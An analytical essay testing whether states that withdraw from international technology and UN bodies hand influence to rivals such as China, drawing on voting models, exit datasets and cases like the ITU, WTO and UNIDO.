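# Does leaving international technology bodies hand influence to rivals? Evidence from telecoms, the internet, UN agencies and AI

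## The claim that withdrawal hands influence to rivals, and how to test it

Telephone networks, aircraft, ships and websites work across borders because governments, firms and engineers have agreed on common rules for them. They reach those agreements in international technology bodies, which range from treaty organisations more than a century old to loose groups of engineers. These bodies produce standards, treaties, recommendations, reports and test methods. The United States helped to build many of them, but it withdrew from some during Donald Trump's first presidency and has been doing so again since January 2025. These withdrawals have repeatedly prompted warnings that China or Russia will now write the rules.

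The vacuum hypothesis is a testable version of that warning: when a state withdraws from an international body, a rival gains influence there and the body's output moves toward the rival's preferences. A rival here is a state whose aims in the body conflict with those of the state that leaves.

American diplomats learn a version of this claim when they arrive at the United Nations. In Just Security's *The United States in Retreat*, former US officials recall the instruction never to leave the American chair empty, and the episode behind it. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council when Soviet-backed North Korean troops moved into South Korea. With no Soviet delegate there to cast a veto, the Council authorised a UN mission to repel the attack. Few cases show so clearly how absence can help a rival, but this is an odd one to generalise from, because the absent state held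 a veto and the Council was deciding on a war. Most technology bodies give no single country a veto, spend years on a text, and have few means of enforcing it.

### Kinds of body

A specialized agency is an autonomous organisation within the wider UN system, with its own treaty, members, budget and head. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with radio spectrum and telecoms standards. Others include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Governments are the voting members, and a government can quit an agency without quitting the UN. Eugene Chen points out in casquebleu's *The U.S. memo on withdrawing from UN organizations* that a government cannot separately quit the UN's own offices and commissions.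 Those are parts of the UN, so a member state can only stop funding them or stop attending.

In an industry standards body, company engineers, sometimes joined by officials, agree on technical specifications so that, for example, one maker's phone works on another maker's network. Because firms send their own staff, a government can ignore such a body for years with little harm to its country. But it can do real damage if it makes attending legally risky for its firms, even when it has no quarrel with the body.

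In a multistakeholder body, companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments make decisions together, whereas in a multilateral body only governments decide. The usual example of a multistakeholder body is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names. *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* (Linzer and Bhatia, 2026) traces today's orderly system of web addresses to the US government's 1998 decision to give that work to an independent multistakeholder body. If US officials stopped attending ICANN's meetings, American companies and engineers would still take part.

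### Four links

People usually tell the vacuum story as a single event, in which one power leaves and the other arrives. It is really four claims in a row:

1. The leaver gives something up: votes, posts, money or expertise.
2. The rival takes up what the leaver dropped.
3. The body's outcomes, meaning its standards, treaties and other products, move toward what the rival wants.
4. Those outcomes bind someone outside the body, or at least change what people there do.

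Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, in January 2026 the United States decided to leave the International Law Commission, a UN panel of legal experts whose drafts often become treaties. The former officials in Just Security call this a plain loss of American influence over the earliest stage of rule-making. But *Opting Out*, Allison Lombardo's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the American candidate had already lost the 2021 election to the Commission. The United States therefore had no seat to give up, only the chance to run for one again.

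Lombardo reports that China sends large delegations to meetings of the UN's regional economic commissions for Asia and Latin America, in Bangkok and Santiago, and shapes the wording of resolutions. That is some evidence that China can influence outcomes, but she doesn't address whether the wording then changes what any ministry or company does.

If each of the four links held independently in 70% of cases, the chain would hold in about one case in four. The links are probably not independent, since a rival that badly wants a post is likely to want to shape the rules as well. Still, even if a count of Chinese officials in UN jobs helps show who took over the roles a departing country gave up, it doesn't establish the content of the rules.

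### Scholars who see an opening for autocracies

The political scientist Christina Cottiero makes the fullest recent case for the hypothesis in *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations* (2026). She argues that governments gain influence over rules through money, well-placed staff and steady diplomatic attention, and that when Washington stops supplying these, other governments see an opportunity and push harder. She cites China, which has enlarged its staff across the UN system while pressing in budget talks to defund human rights work; the Gulf monarchies, which have given more money earmarked for their own priorities; and Russia, which has pursued its goals in technical bodies on arms control and internet governance. A later administration can rejoin a body and pay its arrears fairly quickly, but she argues that the loss of influence might still last because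 expertise and relationships disappeared when the State Department cut staff and closed whole offices.

In *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that disengagement "simply hands their agendas to autocratic rivals". However, they forecast overlapping regional orders with weakened universal institutions in the middle, which would be a less complete transfer of influence than Chinese control of the UN system.

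Days before Trump's second term began, the China specialist Rachel Hulvey wrote more cautiously, in *How “America First” Aids China’s Global Influence* (2025), that American withdrawal is "permissive" of China's goals. On this view, withdrawal removes an obstacle to an ambition China already had. Hulvey also describes how China can gain influence without filling a seat the United States has left. China works at what it calls discourse power, the use of narratives to gain influence, and every American exit supplies material. Chinese officials present the United States as a country that abandons its commitments and China as the responsible power, with developing countries as the main audience. If that wins China votes, it could win them even in bodies the United States never left.

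The evidence for the second link is weaker than the argument. Hulvey notes that Chinese nationals came to head four of the UN's 17 specialized agencies, and presents this as China leading while America retreated. One of the four was the ITU, whose members elected a Chinese secretary-general in 2014, more than two years before Trump first took office and while the United States was a full member. Both Hulvey and Cottiero cite the UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia proposed in 2017 and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, but American negotiators took part in the treaty talks. Linzer and Bhatia use the same treaty to argue nearly the reverse, that the presence of the United States and its allies as a counterweight kept Russia from getting the text it wanted. That is perhaps a good argument for staying, but it isn't evidence of what happens after a state leaves.

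### Analysts who doubt that China wants the role

Da Wei, who directs the Centre for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, agrees that American dominance of global institutions is ending but denies that China will inherit it. Yang reports in *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?* that Da told a seminar in Beijing that China has neither the will nor the capacity to fill the role. A Chinese foreign-policy scholar speaking publicly there has reasons to play down his country's ambitions, so his statement alone is weak evidence.

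Researchers in Germany, who have no such reasons, have reached a similar view. Sabine Mokry of the University of Hamburg told Li (2026), in *How Trump is giving China a chance to reshape global order*, that many people expected China to fill the leadership gap during Trump's first term, but that it largely refrained. Mokry thinks the Chinese government judges foreign commitments by whether they help the Communist Party stay in power, and running a UN agency often doesn't. Claus Soong of the Mercator Institute for China Studies expects Beijing to take the lead only where its national security is directly at stake. His example is the WHO, where China wants to keep Taiwan out.

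Mokry and Hulvey seem to disagree about the same years, but they may be looking at different things. Hulvey counts agency heads and Chinese proposals for new rules on cyberspace and AI, much of it in places where the United States still had a seat. Mokry discusses the positions the United States vacated. It is quite possible that China pushed hard in the bodies it cared about and took little interest in the vacated positions. In that case, the rival's priorities would predict its gains better than the other country's withdrawal does, and the hypothesis to test would be Soong's version, that a rival fills a vacancy only where it already wanted influence.

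### What a test has to exclude

The effect of a withdrawal is the difference between what a body produced and what it would have produced had the leaver stayed. The second outcome, the counterfactual, is never observed, but episodes in which the state stayed can serve as controls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's proposals make up 10 percent of those a body adopts before an exit and 20 percent five years later. In a similar body that nobody left, the rival's share rises from 10 to 18 percent over the same five years. If the two bodies really are alike, the exit explains only about two points of the ten-point rise. Without such controls, a rival whose influence is growing anyway will seem to gain from every departure.

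The rival might have gained influence anyway. China's economy, diplomatic corps and technology firms have all grown, so its influence in technical bodies would probably grow too, whoever else attends. The large Chinese delegations at the regional commissions fit this explanation as well as they fit the claim that withdrawal creates a vacuum, because Beijing was competing for influence there while the Biden administration was still increasing its own engagement.

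Other states may fill the gap instead. Olivier Alais, a technology fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, describes European governments trying to build human rights into the ITU's technical standards. Under Biden they sought American support, largely without success. Now that they no longer expect consensus with Washington, they are moving ahead together. Cottiero gives a small example from June 2026, when China, with Russian backing, wanted to abolish a human rights post in a UN support office for Haiti, and European and Latin American governments, among others, saved it. She doubts that Europe has the money or the diplomats to do this everywhere. But American disengagement did not hand the outcome to a rival in either case, and a study that looked only for Chinese gains would have missed what happened.

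A body can also decline after a member leaves, and a rival gains very little by controlling one that nobody heeds any more. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, who study exits from international organisations, write in Good Authority that a founding member's departure can speed an organisation's collapse and lead other members to leave. They still expect China to fill the gap left by the latest American exits, but this is a forecast, and the research they summarise there deals with why states leave and what they lose by leaving.

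Withdrawal may also change little. Lombardo expects many of the smaller organisations, which never depended on American money or leadership, to carry on "unbothered". This may be the most common result, though commentators tend not to discuss it.

Finally, a country that leaves may keep its influence through its market power. If most of the world's buyers keep choosing American chips, software and cloud services, a recommendation that American firms ignore can go unused for years. The last step in the claim then fails, because the rival gets its text but the text changes little. Governments can also use market power directly. Alais cites restrictions on digital services that affected a judge of the International Criminal Court as a sign of technological leverage used outside any agreed rules. Rivals can benefit from market power too. A Chinese equipment maker with enough customers can spread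 its own way of doing things without approval from any international body, and an American seat would not prevent that.

### Kinds of withdrawal

What a state gives up depends on how it withdraws. Formal exit is the most complete form of withdrawal. The government gives notice, usually waits out a period set by the treaty, and then loses its vote, its place in meetings and its say over budgets and programmes. Governments also use the threat of exit, and sometimes exit itself, to bargain for reforms, and many that leave later return.

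Non-payment, in which a country keeps its seat but withholds money, has lately been the larger part of American policy. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* reports that US administrations budgeted about $4 billion in core contributions, mostly membership dues, for 74 international organisations in fiscal year 2024, and requested $1 billion for 25 of them in 2026. Congress looked set to grant considerably more than that request. Across the ten largest recipients other than NATO, American funding commitments of all kinds fell from about $11.1 billion in 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025. Under the UN Charter, a country two years behind on its dues can also lose its vote in the General Assembly, and Lombardo wrote in January 2026 that the United States was close to that deadline.

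A state can stay away from a body's meetings without giving formal notice or ending its membership. The United States sent no delegation to the 2025 UN climate conference while it was still a party to the climate convention. A member can also skip part of a meeting and so be absent when delegates draft a particular text. Alais reports that at an ITU development conference in Baku in November 2025, American delegates announced they were leaving several ad hoc groups because, they said, negotiations had drifted from telecommunications into ideology.

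Withdrawal can take two other forms. A government can negotiate to the end and then refuse to sign. It keeps all its influence over the text during the negotiations, but learns only later whether other countries apply the text. A government can also pass laws that keep its firms out of a standards body, often as a side effect of a policy aimed at something else.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

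On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations, 35 of them outside the UN and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. For the UN entities, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part or stops paying, as far as the law allows.

Only a few of the 66 have much to do with technology. They include the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that coordinate on free expression and privacy online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, through which governments and companies help countries build up their cyber defences. The list also includes a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, such as cyberattacks combined with disinformation, and the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe panel of constitutional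 lawyers that has argued for stricter rules on spyware. The UN bodies on the list that are most closely related to technology are the trade and development conference (UNCTAD), the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the UN University.

The simple form of the hypothesis fits some of these bodies poorly, including the Freedom Online Coalition. Neither China nor Russia belongs to it, so neither can take over the American place. Linzer and Bhatia describe a less direct harm. Like-minded governments and outside experts used the coalition to prepare for harder negotiations elsewhere, including those on the cybercrime treaty, and without the United States they may be less well organised for the next one. If that is right, the damage will appear in a different body from the one Washington left.

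The withdrawals involved little money. The Center for Global Development found that the United States has left 22 of the 160 organisations it funded in 2023, counting its separate exits from the WHO and UNESCO. Those 22 received about $648 million, or 4 percent of the total, and the share falls below 1 percent without the WHO and UNESCO. Only six of the 66 organisations listed in the order are formal intergovernmental organisations under von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition, which requires at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Chen called the order "more bark than bite" because the UN entities on the list had received no American money since Trump returned to office.

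The administration kept its place in the agencies that write technical rules, including the ITU, ICAO, the IMO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its reasons are close to the vacuum hypothesis. "We have to block and tackle Chinese influence," Mike Waltz said at his confirmation hearing as ambassador to the UN, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s UN envoy pick Waltz says US needs strong voice* (2025). When the list of withdrawals came out, *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) reported that officials wanted to spend instead on expanding American influence in standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and named the ITU, the IMO and the International Labour Organization. In April, Waltz told senators that the rules of the ITU and ICAO "directly affect Americans, their jobs, and their security"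 (*Statement of Ambassador Michael Waltz*, 2026). He also took credit for stopping a carbon charge on shipping at the IMO the previous October. In July, he told a House committee that the administration was fighting for American candidates in UN agencies so that air traffic controllers would keep speaking English and global telecoms would stay "free and fair" (a second *Statement of Ambassador Michael Waltz*, 2026).

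Critics and officials therefore both think that an empty seat in a body that writes important technical rules would help China, but they disagree about which bodies those are.

This makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a government stays where it fears a rival's gains and leaves where it sees little at stake, the vacuum effect should be weak among its exits even if the hypothesis is true. If no rival gains influence at the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which is also on the list, that is not evidence of what would follow an American exit from the ITU. The exits are also very recent, while standards and treaties take years to write. And the exits continue. Trump's review of other memberships was still open when he signed the order, and in September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus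 had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026). The useful evidence therefore has to come from older absences, and from bodies where the United States kept its seat and a rival gained anyway.

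## How decision rules change what an absence does

The effect of an absence depends on how many votes a proposal needs and on where the remaining members stand. By staying away in 1950, the Soviet Union lost the chance to veto the Korean resolution, whereas in a body that decides by majority it would have lost only one vote.

### Seven members on a line

In this invented example, a body of seven members decides how far governments should control a technology. Possible rules run from 0 (full state control) to 100 (full industry control). The members prefer rules at 10, 20, 35, 45, 60, 75 and 90, and the current rule is 50. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to its preference. The member at 90 is the one that will leave, and the member at 10 is its rival.

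Under majority rule a proposal needs four of the seven votes. If anyone may propose amendments, the body ends up at 45, the position of the middle member. The members at 45, 60, 75 and 90 all prefer 45 to any lower text, and the members at 10, 20, 35 and 45 all prefer it to any higher one. The economist Duncan Black set out this logic in 1948, and political scientists call it the median voter theorem. It makes no difference how extreme the departing member is, because a member at 61 would pull the result up exactly as much as a member at 90.

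Suppose the member at 90 now leaves. A proposal still needs four votes, but only six members remain, so there is no longer a single middle member. Once the body adopts a text anywhere from 35 to 45, it can stay in place, because neither side can find a fourth vote to move it. That is a loss for the leaver, because before its exit four members would have voted to move a text at 40 back up to 45. But the exit hasn't made it any easier to move the rule away from 50, because the rival's side still needs the member at 45.

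If the member at 75 also leaves, five members remain, three votes make a majority, and the median falls to 35. The rival's side no longer needs the vote of the member at 45. So whether allies also leave matters more than whether the first country leaves.

Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no participant sustains an objection, so a member's exit changes the result only if that member was the last objector. Suppose the rival proposes to move the rule from 50 to 40. The members at 60, 75 and 90 are all closer to 50 than to 40, so they block it. If the member at 90 leaves, the other two still block it, and if the member at 75 leaves as well, the member at 60 can block it alone.

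This assumes that members who dislike a proposal will object to it. Some delegations may have been happy to let the largest member take the blame for blocking, and may not object themselves once it leaves. Checking whether any other member objected on the record would help test this assumption in a real case.

The leaver may also be more isolated than in this example. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), states that leave have often drifted away from the policies other members prefer. If the members at 60 and 75 were at 40 and 44 instead, only the member at 90 would object to a text at 40, and its exit would let that text pass. Under majority rule, the body would have adopted the text even with the member at 90 present, so the exit of an isolated state matters most under consensus.

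### Who writes the draft

Most delegates vote on a text that somebody has drafted rather than choosing freely among all the points on a line, and the drafter can pick whichever acceptable version suits it best. Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, models this with two states, one that drafts and one that can block. The blocking state accepts anything at least as close to its own position as the status quo is. The drafter therefore proposes the point equally far from the blocking state on the other side. If the status quo is 50 and the blocking state is at 45, the drafter proposes 40.

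The table applies this to the seven members. The rival at 10 drafts the text, and the others can only accept or reject it. A member equally far from both options accepts.

| Members who have left | Median | Result under majority rule | Result under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| 90 | 35 to 45 | 40 | 50 |
| 90 and 75 | 35 | 20 | 50 |
| 90, 75 and 60 | 20 to 35 | 20 | 40 |

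With this drafter, the leaver's exit changes neither the majority result nor the consensus result. When its ally at 75 leaves, the majority result moves by twenty points, because the drafter then needs the vote of the member at 35, who accepts anything down to 20. Under consensus, the text doesn't move until three members have left.

Controlling the draft can matter more than having a vote. If the member at 90 controlled the draft in the full body of seven, it would propose nothing, and the rule would stay at 50 even though four members want a lower number. If that member leaves and the rival takes over the drafting, the result under majority rule falls to 40. The whole ten-point loss comes from the change of drafter. Few real drafters have this much control, since others can usually propose amendments. Still, a country that gives up the chair of a working group may lose more influence than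 one that gives up a vote.

A member can also shape a draft without blocking anything. Columbia SIPA's *Bargaining in the UN Security Council* gives the example of Resolution 1674, which endorsed parts of the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine on international action against mass atrocities. Russia and China had serious misgivings but let the resolution pass. Its text limited what the Council could do and required the Council's approval for any action under the doctrine. This influence would not show up in a count of vetoes. If both countries had been absent, the drafters would have had less reason to include those limits.

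With new technologies, however, there is often no existing rule to fall back on. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that states in this field mostly agree that some arrangement would help them all but disagree over which one, and that relative power helps to settle the dispute. Suppose each of the seven members considers having no standard as bad as having one 60 points from its preferred position. Under consensus, any text from 30 to 70 can then pass, and a drafter at 10 will choose 30, the lowest number the member at 90 accepts. If that member leaves, nobody objects to texts between 15 and 30, because the most demanding remaining member, at 75, accepts anything down to 15. The drafter then chooses 15. Consensus may therefore protect an absent country quite well where rules already exist, but much less well where the body is writing the first ones.

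### Threatening to leave

A government can use the prospect of its exit as leverage. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and pressing for change from inside "voice". In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans build on Hirschman with a model in which a dominant group can push through policies at a weaker group's expense. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose membership is worth 10 units to the weaker group, and leaving without a legal right to do so would do it 4 units of harm through disruption and lost reputation.

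- With a veto, the weaker group blocks every harmful policy and keeps its 10.
- With a right to leave but no veto, it ends up with 0, because the dominant group takes everything it can without driving the weaker group out.
- With neither, it ends up at minus 4, because it will put up with that much before paying the cost of leaving.

A right to leave therefore protects a country much less than a veto does, but it has some value even if nobody uses it. Daßler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 264 organisations founded since the 1940s. Exit clauses appear in 41 percent of those that decide by unanimity, 57 percent of those that decide by majority, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. This is consistent with countries that lack a veto insisting on a way out before they join. The researchers don't claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since founders choose both at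 once.

In Slapin's model, a threat to leave wins concessions when leaving would do little harm to the country making the threat and a lot of harm to the others. When the reverse is true, the possibility of exit weakens that country. Britain experienced both. Harold Wilson's government threatened to leave the European Community in 1974 and won better terms. In 1978, during talks on a European monetary system, France and Germany responded to British resistance by threatening to go ahead without Britain, which then lost its leverage. Margaret Thatcher later succeeded by staying and obstructing, and in 1984 the other members granted Britain a two-thirds budget rebate. Slapin fits the model to this history after the fact, so the rebate is more an illustration of the argument than a test of it.

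An organisation's performance also affects which countries win concessions. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied reforms at the World Bank from 1944 to 2018 and found that concessions usually went to the allies of its major stakeholders. But when the Bank was performing badly, it made concessions to other countries to prevent unrest or exits.

Threats to leave make before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret. If a country wins its concession and stays, as the United States did after threatening to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018, no exit appears in the record. A body may also soften a text to keep a member, then drop the concession if the member leaves anyway. The text would then seem to move toward the rival's position when it was only returning to its original one.

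### Markets outside the room

A country that can act alone, for example because it has a large market, also benefits from that power while it is still a member. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) analyses a superpower that can act without the Council's approval. This outside option helps the superpower get agreements that other members would otherwise have vetoed, though usually not the agreement it likes best.

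In the seven-member example, with 50 in force, the members at 10, 20, 35 and 45 would all block a move to 70 under consensus. Suppose the member at 90 could act alone and pull everyone's actual practice to 80, but doing so would hurt it as much as moving 15 points further from its ideal. The others would then compare 70 with 80 rather than 50, and none of them would be worse off with 70. The member at 90 would also accept 70, which is 20 points from its ideal, because acting alone would be equivalent to ending up 25 points away. But the others have to believe it would really act alone. Voeten shows that doubt about this can lead to unilateral action that every side would have preferred to avoid.

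A state gets these concessions while it is still negotiating. Once it has left, its influence depends on whether others can ignore it without serious loss. *Ruling the World* (Gruber 2000) uses the term "go-it-alone power" for the position of states that would keep benefiting from an arrangement even if the losers stayed out. The losers may then join even though they would have preferred that the arrangement never existed. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but the logic also applies to a standards body after a member leaves. A departing state with the larger market can largely ignore the body's new standards, but if the remaining members have the larger market, the departing state's firms may have to follow standards their government did nothing to shape. The vacuum hypothesis is most worrying in the second case.

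A powerful state may also move the work to another body. *Theory before Policy* (2015), a chapter on the governance of communications markets, points out that the choice of institution already implies an agenda for future bargaining, and that changing the rules may require a different lead institution. A government that leaves one body could therefore draft the rules in another, and a study of the first body alone would overstate the government's loss of influence.

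Exits may also make everyone more cautious. Adopting a common standard can make it harder for a state to go back to working alone, which weakens its bargaining position in later talks. In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, Urpelainen (2012) uses a formal model to show that uncertainty about this effect impedes deep agreements. Members who suspect that others may soon leave might settle for vague texts, which would do little to help any rival.

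### What to expect from each type of body

In agencies with one vote per country, such as the ITU, UNESCO and the WHO, one departure among more than 190 members barely changes the median position. Outcomes should shift mainly when allies also leave, or when the departing country gives up a drafting role or stops paying for the staff who prepare texts. If none of these happens and a text still moves toward the rival's position, the rival's own growth is the likelier explanation. These agencies also tend to vote on posts but seek consensus on texts, so an exit could affect an election without changing the recommendations.

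Where a body decides by consensus, a member's exit should let a rival's proposal pass only if no one else is willing to object. Many treaty talks work this way, as do industry bodies such as 3GPP, which writes the 5G specifications and can vote if consensus fails. An absence should matter more when the subject is new than when existing rules are being revised. Refusing to sign at the end of negotiations should affect how many countries apply the text more than it affects what the text contains.

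In industry and multistakeholder bodies, a law that makes attendance risky for firms should do more damage than a formal withdrawal by officials.

AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes produce declarations, reports and test methods that are not binding, so an absent government has no decisive vote to lose. Its absence would probably mean less expertise and less adoption of what these bodies produce. A rival would gain only by doing the drafting and testing itself, and its methods would matter only if the leading AI developers used them. Most of those developers are American, so if the United States left, these bodies would probably lose practical influence well before their work moved toward Chinese preferences.

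## What the record of past withdrawals shows

Political scientists have compiled lists of past withdrawals and tracked what happened to the institutions afterwards. Most of this research is about whether an institution survived, not who gained influence in it, but it still helps to test parts of the vacuum hypothesis.

### American withdrawals since 1945

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) counts 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020, 50 from international organisations and 65 from agreements. Its broad definition of withdrawal includes formal exits, but also cases in which the United States kept its membership and cut off all funding, or signed an agreement and never ratified it, as with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

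For each case, Heinkelmann-Wild compared the ten years before the withdrawal with the ten years after it, on three measures:

- Participation: did other countries stay in the organisation, or keep ratifying the agreement?
- Commitment: did they fill the hole in the budget, or go on accepting the agreement's rules in public?
- Activity: did regular meetings continue?

An institution counted as resilient only if it held steady or improved on all three measures, and a decline on any one counted as decay. For withdrawals after 2009, ten years had not yet passed, so the comparison used the years available.

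About 65 percent of the institutions were resilient. Organisations did better than agreements, with 40 of 50 holding up against 36 of 65. (Those figures add up to 76, although the paper gives the total as 75.)

Heinkelmann-Wild found that four features set the survivors apart. The finding comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no result varies with several features at once.

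| Feature | How the study measured it | Average change in the chance of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Strong institution | One-unit rise on an index of precise and binding rules, a large independent secretariat, and powers to monitor, settle disputes and enforce | +38 points |
| Human rights content | Whether the institution deals at least partly with human rights | +28 points |
| Other powerful members | Each further member with large military, economic and human resources and little dependence on trade with the United States | +2.5 points |
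| American relevance | Whether cooperation made little sense without American assets, or the United States worked against the institution from outside | −29 points |

The effect of a single powerful member looks small, but moving from the lowest number of such members in the data to the highest raises the chance of resilience by about 62 percentage points. The figure for American relevance combines two quite different situations, one where the United States owns something the others can't replace, such as a nuclear arsenal, and one where it puts pressure on the countries that stayed, as it did after leaving the Iran nuclear deal.

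Outcomes did not detectably differ between cases where the United States formally left and cases where it only stopped paying or ratifying, though 115 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. The result for strong institutions is somewhat fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Heinkelmann-Wild replaced the index with a single component, such as the size of the secretariat. All 115 cases are withdrawals, so the study can't show how many similar institutions would have decayed over the same years if the United States had stayed.

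A larger problem is that resilience measures whether an institution survives, not whose preferences prevail in it. If China paid the missing dues after an American exit, recruited new members and rewrote the programme, the institution would still count as resilient. China is also one of the powerful members whose presence makes resilience more likely, so the statistic cannot distinguish a European rescue from a Chinese takeover. Heinkelmann-Wild warned in the same paper that new leaders might convert institutions to illiberal purposes. One example was the UN Human Rights Council, where China was trying to fill the gap left by the United States and to redefine human rights.

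### A less cheerful recount

Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* has since extended the list to 2024, with more than 160 cases. Trump's first term doesn't stand out much, since withdrawals were at a similar level under Bill Clinton, according to data Heinkelmann-Wild contributed to the *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025).

But the estimate of resilience has since fallen sharply. *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2025), an essay based on the author's 2024 dissertation, sorts 110 cases into three groups instead of two. Other countries' support stayed stable in 32 cases (29 percent), the institution survived but showed signs of decay in 62 (56 percent), and it failed in 16. Heinkelmann-Wild still calls this remarkable resilience, which is fair if survival is the test, since the institution survived in about 85 percent of cases. But the share that came through unharmed is less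 than half of what the 2021 paper reported. The essay doesn't explain the change, though stricter coding is the most likely reason. The regression results above rest on the older coding, in a paper that its author described as work in progress.

Heinkelmann-Wild also concludes in the essay, based on the dataset and more than 50 interviews with officials, that non-Western rivals hardly ever tried to take the lead in abandoned institutions and rebuild them for illiberal ends. Western powers, above all the European Union and its members, mostly filled the gap. Rivals gained in smaller ways. China could pose as the champion of free trade and climate protection, and Russia justified leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory, by pointing to the American exit.

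In the World Trade Organization, China let the EU lead the response to US obstruction, even though China was strong there itself. The United States stayed a member but blocked the appointment of judges to the appeals body, which left the organisation unable to issue binding final rulings. The EU organised a substitute appeals system among willing members, including China. In *Multilateralism without the United States* (Louis, 2025), Heinkelmann-Wild says China deliberately left the lead to the EU because Beijing judged that Europeans would be more persuasive. The members were trying to save the old procedure, and there is no sign that they moved it toward Chinese preferences.

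However, "hardly ever" is a researcher's judgement, and the essay gives no count of attempted takeovers. The cases are also a skewed sample. The essay says that during Trump's first term, of the institutions it disliked, the United States left only those where it could neither shape nor block decisions. It stayed in the World Trade Organization, where it could block them. If that pattern holds more widely, past exits are, like those of January 2026, a poor guide to what would happen if the United States left a body where it has real power.

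### The exception: UNIDO

The strongest example of a rival filling a gap comes from the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build industry. When the United States left at the end of 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget.

UNIDO recovered at first. It cut staff and reorganised, and those reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, according to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. But Britain withdrew in 2012, and eight more countries followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. China meanwhile raised its contributions, and Li Yong, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance, became director general in 2013. Heinkelmann-Wild told Louis that China gradually gained influence and used the organisation to give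 its Belt and Road infrastructure programme the appearance of UN backing. A German director general has only recently reduced that influence.

This fits the seven-member example, in which the first exit changed the result much less than the departure of allies did. It also shows a weakness in the ten-year windows, because one that opened with the American exit would have closed in 2006, years before Li took office. The statistics could therefore undercount slow gains of this kind.

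UNIDO runs projects and gives advice but does not make rules, so China gained money, posts and publicity. The case supports the claim that a rival can take the place of countries that leave, but China's larger role there led to no standard or treaty that bound anyone else.

The conditions that protected other institutions may also be weakening. In a December 2025 LMU interview, *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test*, Heinkelmann-Wild said that Europe was doing less to fill the gaps than during Trump's first term. He attributed this to the rise of right-wing populism, distrust and economic damage left over from the pandemic, and the threat from Russia, which diverts money to defence and makes governments afraid to provoke Washington. If rivals seldom took over because Europe filled the gaps, they may now do so more often.

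### Exits by all countries

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas made the widest count, covering all countries since 1914. They found 488 exits from formal international organisations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. There were three or four withdrawals a year in total, with no upward trend.

The researchers put the share of leavers that later return at 40 percent in the 2024 article and at about half in their 2026 brief. About 90 percent of threats to leave never lead to an exit. A government may drop a threat because it won a concession or because it was bluffing, so this figure doesn't show how often threats succeed.

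Leaving an organisation also harms a country's dealings outside it by damaging its reputation for keeping commitments, and the 2024 article reviews several attempts to measure this harm. Bakaki and Böhmelt found that countries leaving economic organisations were less likely to sign bilateral trade agreements in the following year. Schmidt found that other states ratified fewer treaties with countries that had pulled out of earlier ones. However, Peinhardt and Wellhausen found that states leaving investment treaties kept most of their legal protections, because other treaties overlapped with the ones they had left. This work suggests that some of the damage from an exit appears in later negotiations elsewhere, but none of it shows that a rival gained what the leaver lost.

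The 2024 article mainly examines whether exits kill organisations. Its data cover 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, meaning that they fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved their headquarters. The researchers used a Cox model to estimate how a withdrawal announced in one year changed an organisation's risk of death in the next. Unlike the study of American withdrawals, this one has a comparison group, because most organisations in most years lost no members.

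Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no significant link between withdrawals in general and the death of an organization. But the estimate is very imprecise. The published coefficient implies a risk about 1.6 times the normal one, with a margin of error from 0.4 to about 6 times, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with a fairly large one.

An organisation's risk of dying was roughly five times as high when a founding member left, but fewer than one in a hundred die in a normal year, so most would survive the loss of a founder. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing its new treaty, and the council died in 1990. It had been trying to hold up the price of tin while demand fell and outside producers flooded the market, and no member could have fixed that by staying.

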